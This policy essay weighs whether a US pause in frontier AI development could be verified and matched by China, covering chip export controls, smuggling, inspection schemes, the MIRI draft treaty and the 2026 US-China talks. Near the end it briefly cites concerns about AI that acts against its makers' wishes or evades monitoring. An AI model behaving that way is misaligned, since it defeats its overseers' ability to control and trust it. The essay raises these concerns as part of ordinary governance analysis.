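Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. China has about 15 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and the United States has about 75 per cent, which fits his account. But American companies would probably lead even without the embargo, because they spend far more.

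But Chinese companies have kept producing strong models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rules. V3 was the basis of the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

Muhammad Amir thinks the controls mainly pushed China to develop substitutes (*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Australian Institute of International Affairs). He notes that within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. The phone is good evidence that China could make fairly advanced chips, but weaker evidence that it could equip large AI data centres, which each need tens of thousands of AI chips. AI chips are also much bigger than phone chips, so a defect is more likely to ruin one.

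Smuggling also weakens American controls on exports of AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. Smugglers usually buy through companies in third countries and falsify the paperwork.

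A Chinese company can also avoid importing chips by renting time on them in a foreign data centre. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to such rentals. Four days later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that remote access had been curtailed. It was still too early to know how well the new rules worked.

He also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. If the Chinese government would rather accept slower AI progress for a few years than depend on American suppliers, offering it more American chips in exchange for restraint may persuade it less than the American government expects. Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", but he was defending his government's policy when he said so.

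### How long the leverage would last

A leading state that stopped developing AI would still have a better model than its rivals for a while. Estimates of how long that lead would last usually rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so they are a rough guide to how far behind China is.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. The gap is larger in cybersecurity.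 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

These figures understate the American lead, because the leading companies have better models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes charts Anthropic released in December that include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

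A three-month gap means only that China's best open model is now as good as America's best public one was three months ago. If America stopped, China would not necessarily catch up in three months. In Gan's model, a follower takes twice its original lag to catch up, because it loses the help it used to get from the leader. If that ratio held, a follower three months behind would need about six months.

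The chip advantage should last longer. China could match the best American model and still lack the computing power to run it for as many users, or to run as many AI researchers at once. But under a limit on training, American companies could no longer use their chips to build stronger models, so part of this advantage would go unused. Each year of export controls also gives Chinese chipmakers more time to improve in a protected home market.

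The United States could therefore bargain as the clear leader in AI models for perhaps half a year, and over chips for several years. The Anti-Bribery Convention came twenty years after the American ban, and the Montreal Protocol came nine years after the aerosol ban. An agreement on AI would have to come much faster, or rely almost entirely on American leverage over chips.

### What inspectors could check

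Any deal over chips would need inspectors, because neither government would trust the other's claims. The inspectors could look for undeclared chips, examine data centres and check what the computers in them were doing.

Counting new chips is the easiest part, because so few factories make them. An inspectorate could record each chip when it left the factory and require its owner to report where it was. Carlsmith lists devices that could help, including chips that transmit their location or connect only to approved machines. Chips already in use are harder to find. If smugglers did bring 140,000 chips into China in 2024, an inspectorate would start with a large gap in its records.

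Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, enough for a small town. Satellites can photograph the buildings and the power lines.

It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched it. Snapshots from an undeclared run would match no record. Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2025 and found six largely independent approaches, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers. They warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or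 thoroughly tested.

The most detailed plan is the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It assumes that the United States and China would lead the coalition together.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
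| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
| Research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify | Forbidden |

The threshold of 16 chips is low because a secret project could combine many small clusters. Sixteen H100s alone, running at 40 per cent of top speed, would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. The treaty's designers think their plan could work with today's methods of developing AI but might fail if those methods changed. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

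### A cluster as evidence of intent

The navy's equipment clause is a tempting precedent for treating a large cluster as proof of a forbidden training run.

However, a trader had few honest reasons to sail to West Africa with shackles and a slave deck, while most owners of AI chips have an honest reason to own them. A company can use the same cluster to answer customers' questions by day and train a new model at night. Banning every large cluster would therefore close much of the AI industry, whereas condemning ships for carrying shackles was fair to nearly every merchant.

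The clause made the owner show an innocent purpose for suspicious gear, so the captain did not have to prove guilt. An AI treaty could likewise let a company keep a large cluster if it could show what the cluster was for. The MIRI draft comes close to this by allowing clusters in monitored facilities.

Checking a company's explanation is becoming harder as training changes. Developers usually build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, which keeps thousands of chips busy on a single joint calculation. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and developers reward good results. Most of the computation in this second stage is running the model repeatedly, which looks a lot like serving customers. An inspector who measured only power and network traffic could easily confuse reinforcement learning with customer use.

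### Inspectors and secrets

Closer inspection would expose secrets that the company and its government want to keep. Carlsmith describes this problem for a treaty that lets development continue when a developer can show that it is safe. If the United States had to give details of its next model to an international body with some Chinese staff, American officials would assume that the design had reached Beijing the same day. Such a leak could speed up any secret Chinese project and so shorten the pause that the inspection was meant to protect.

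A milder version of this problem has already come up in a cooperative inspection. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might "accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment, which a rival government would be much less willing to do.

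Simple totals may expose fewer secrets than detailed evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power among different uses. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit would check the figures. Another government could use a figure for computing power without learning how a model works, but it would still need some way to confirm that the figure was complete.

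### Why limits on computing power wear out

Even a perfect count of chips would not reveal how capable a model was. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world when they appeared, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit set at that level would not have stopped them.

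Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is a nearly threefold gain each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after pretraining, and finds a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times. The table applies these rates to the example of 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

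| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9,700 | 3,200 |
| 16 times | 1,800 | 110 |
| 60 times | 480 | 8 |

At the lowest rate, inspectors would have at least two years in which a rival's training run still needed a large building. At the highest rate, the chips needed for the run would fit in a garage by the end of the second year, and even the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold would be too high.

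The highest rate probably exaggerates the danger. It depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could beat those models with less computing power. Some improvements also help only developers who already have a lot of computing power, so a small secret project would not get the full benefit.

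A pause would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing power to the power of 0.45. Under this formula, a laboratory that kept the same staff but had only a tenth of its research chips would progress about 64 per cent more slowly. Tadepalli concludes that governments should limit computing power for research as well as for training. The exact exponents are guesses, but a treaty that covered only the final training run would miss much of the research that reduces the cost of the next one.

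Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition could prevent dangerous AI for a few years by controlling computing power and tightening the limits over time. He is much more doubtful that it could do so for decades.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure in November 2026. Developers would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, until they could better understand and monitor AI. Unlike a count of operations, the loss also reflects improvements in algorithms.

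Kaplan welcomed the idea but found three faults with it, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out in detail.

- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost.
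- Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce AI that acts against its makers' wishes.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that laboratories under a pretraining limit could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan would track several measures together, including a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are better measures of danger, but a foreign inspector would need access to the finished model to check them, which again raises the problem of secrets.

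### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have no AI agreement that comes close to requiring inspectors. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda at the last two.

| Date | What happened | What was left open |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents to report, and how much to disclose |
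| 16 November | The United States tightened its chip controls | How well the rules on rented chips would work |
| 19 November | Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" | What "minimum" meant |
| 20 November | Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side would check |

The September agreement followed a three-day summit in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet next by November, and that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes a one-page Chinese statement with few details. The statement confirmed the channel and the dialogue, and added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.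 Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability between the two countries last beyond their leaders' personal diplomacy.

In Shenzhen in November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of the guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said the same day that he opposed strong regulations to control AI and would not allow them. He is therefore very unlikely to have had a limit on frontier development in mind.

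The point about military decisions is more definite. Bessent said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This extends the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Keeping a human involved would not slow down either country's AI companies, and Bessent said the point had nothing to do with competition. He added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

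Amir's article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs helps explain why the two governments could agree on human control over lethal force and emergency communication channels. He argues that both are useful to a state whatever its rival does. A general does not want his weapons to start a war by accident, even if the enemy is less careful. A pause is different because each side gives up an advantage and has to trust the other to do the same.

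These talks are therefore a poor test of whether restraint spreads. China makes companies register public chatbots and screen the chatbots' output, and the United States briefly held back a few finished models. But neither has capped the training of stronger models, so neither could ask the other to match a cap. The agreements show that the two governments can discuss AI while competing over it, but not how China would respond if the United States stopped training stronger models.

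The chip controls also don't show whether rivals would follow a state that limits AI. The United States tightened them three days before the November meeting, and Xi still met Trump, so the new controls did not stop the talks. But there is no sign that they helped, since the guardrails were vague and the Chinese government did not promise to limit anything in return for chips.

### What Chinese officials want

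Chinese leaders have expressed concern about AI safety for several years. At Davos in January 2025, the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car and said that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. Official Chinese guidance also mentions the risk that people could lose control of AI. A government with these views might at least listen to a proposal for common limits.

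However, China's leaders still want to accelerate AI development. The global AI initiative that Xi announced in 2023 affirmed every country's right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that held others back. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of chips among the obstacles to its development. He also proposed an international cooperation body, which 29 states agreed to found a year later. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI alone, notes that Chinese leaders have also warned of "new historical injustices" in AI.

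This language would make it particularly hard for China to accept an American proposal that both countries freeze AI development where it stands. A freeze would leave China behind in models and with about a fifth as much computing power as America. Chinese officials could easily see it as another form of the chip controls, with safety as the excuse, just as French newspapers saw British searches as a bid to control the sea.

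A limit on the most advanced AI may not interfere much with the Chinese government's plans. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services, which a ban on superintelligence would not prevent. But the head of Alibaba said a month later that superintelligence was his company's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek has long aimed to build AI that can match people at most tasks. Beijing might accept a limit that let China keep spreading today's AI and gave it more chips to do so, but it would have much less reason to accept one that left US controls on chip exports in place.

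### Would a pause in one country slow the others?

People who support a unilateral pause often argue that China depends on American progress. Chinese developers can learn from what American companies publish, copy features that sell well, and train their own models on the answers of American ones (distillation). If most Chinese progress came from these sources, an American pause would slow China too, even without a treaty or pressure.

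*America First* makes this case but calls it speculation. It also acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use, and that nobody knows how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copying. The essay proposes measuring what share of each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models. If the share were high, American action alone might be nearly as effective as a global agreement and much faster.

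A follower that copies can still get close to the leader, though, because it has things to copy until it has nearly caught up. The slowdown would also come mostly at the beginning, when AI is less dangerous, and the gap would be smaller later, when a pause would matter more. Copying is therefore a better reason to expect that China wouldn't gain a runaway lead than to expect that it would stop.

One version of this proposal would keep more of the American lead. American companies could delay releasing new models while continuing to develop them in secret, leaving Chinese developers with nothing new to copy. But this would do little about an accident inside an American laboratory, and the danger that worries most supporters of a pause could arise before any release.

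Opponents of acting alone expect China to take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials fear this. Carlsmith favours preparing for restraint but takes this fear seriously. He thinks an authoritarian state might use advanced AI to gain permanent power over others, and criticises some safety advocates for not admitting that restraint could make this more likely.

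A more careful objection is that a pause now would use up time that would be more valuable later. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If it pauses for three months now, it will have only three left when its models become much more dangerous and safety work most needs the extra time. Carlsmith calls slowing down to work on safety without falling behind "burning a lead", and a leader can do this only once with the same lead. On this view, if the United States held back too early, the race would be closer and both countries would have less time to be careful.

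Supporters reply that if the Chinese government were well ahead, it would feel less pressure to hurry and might use some of its lead for safety. Or, they say, it might stop too, because it had been racing mainly to avoid falling behind. Both outcomes are possible, but they depend on Chinese leaders fearing AI more than they want to overtake the United States, and official Chinese statements offer evidence for and against that.

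If two governments would each hold back as long as the other did, as in Carlsmith's example, each may still press ahead because it expects the other to. He thinks a credible sign of willingness to hold back could break this pattern. A complete American halt would be the clearest sign, but it would also do the most damage if it proved a mistake. Opening a data centre to inspection, or making some chip sales depend on safety rules, would risk less and would let the US see how China responds.

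American restraint has been tested once, by accident, when Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks in the summer of 2026. Chinese developers lost access to two models they might have been copying, so their progress should have slowed if they depended heavily on American releases. But a slowdown of a few weeks can't be distinguished from the ordinary gaps between releases, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models were still available.
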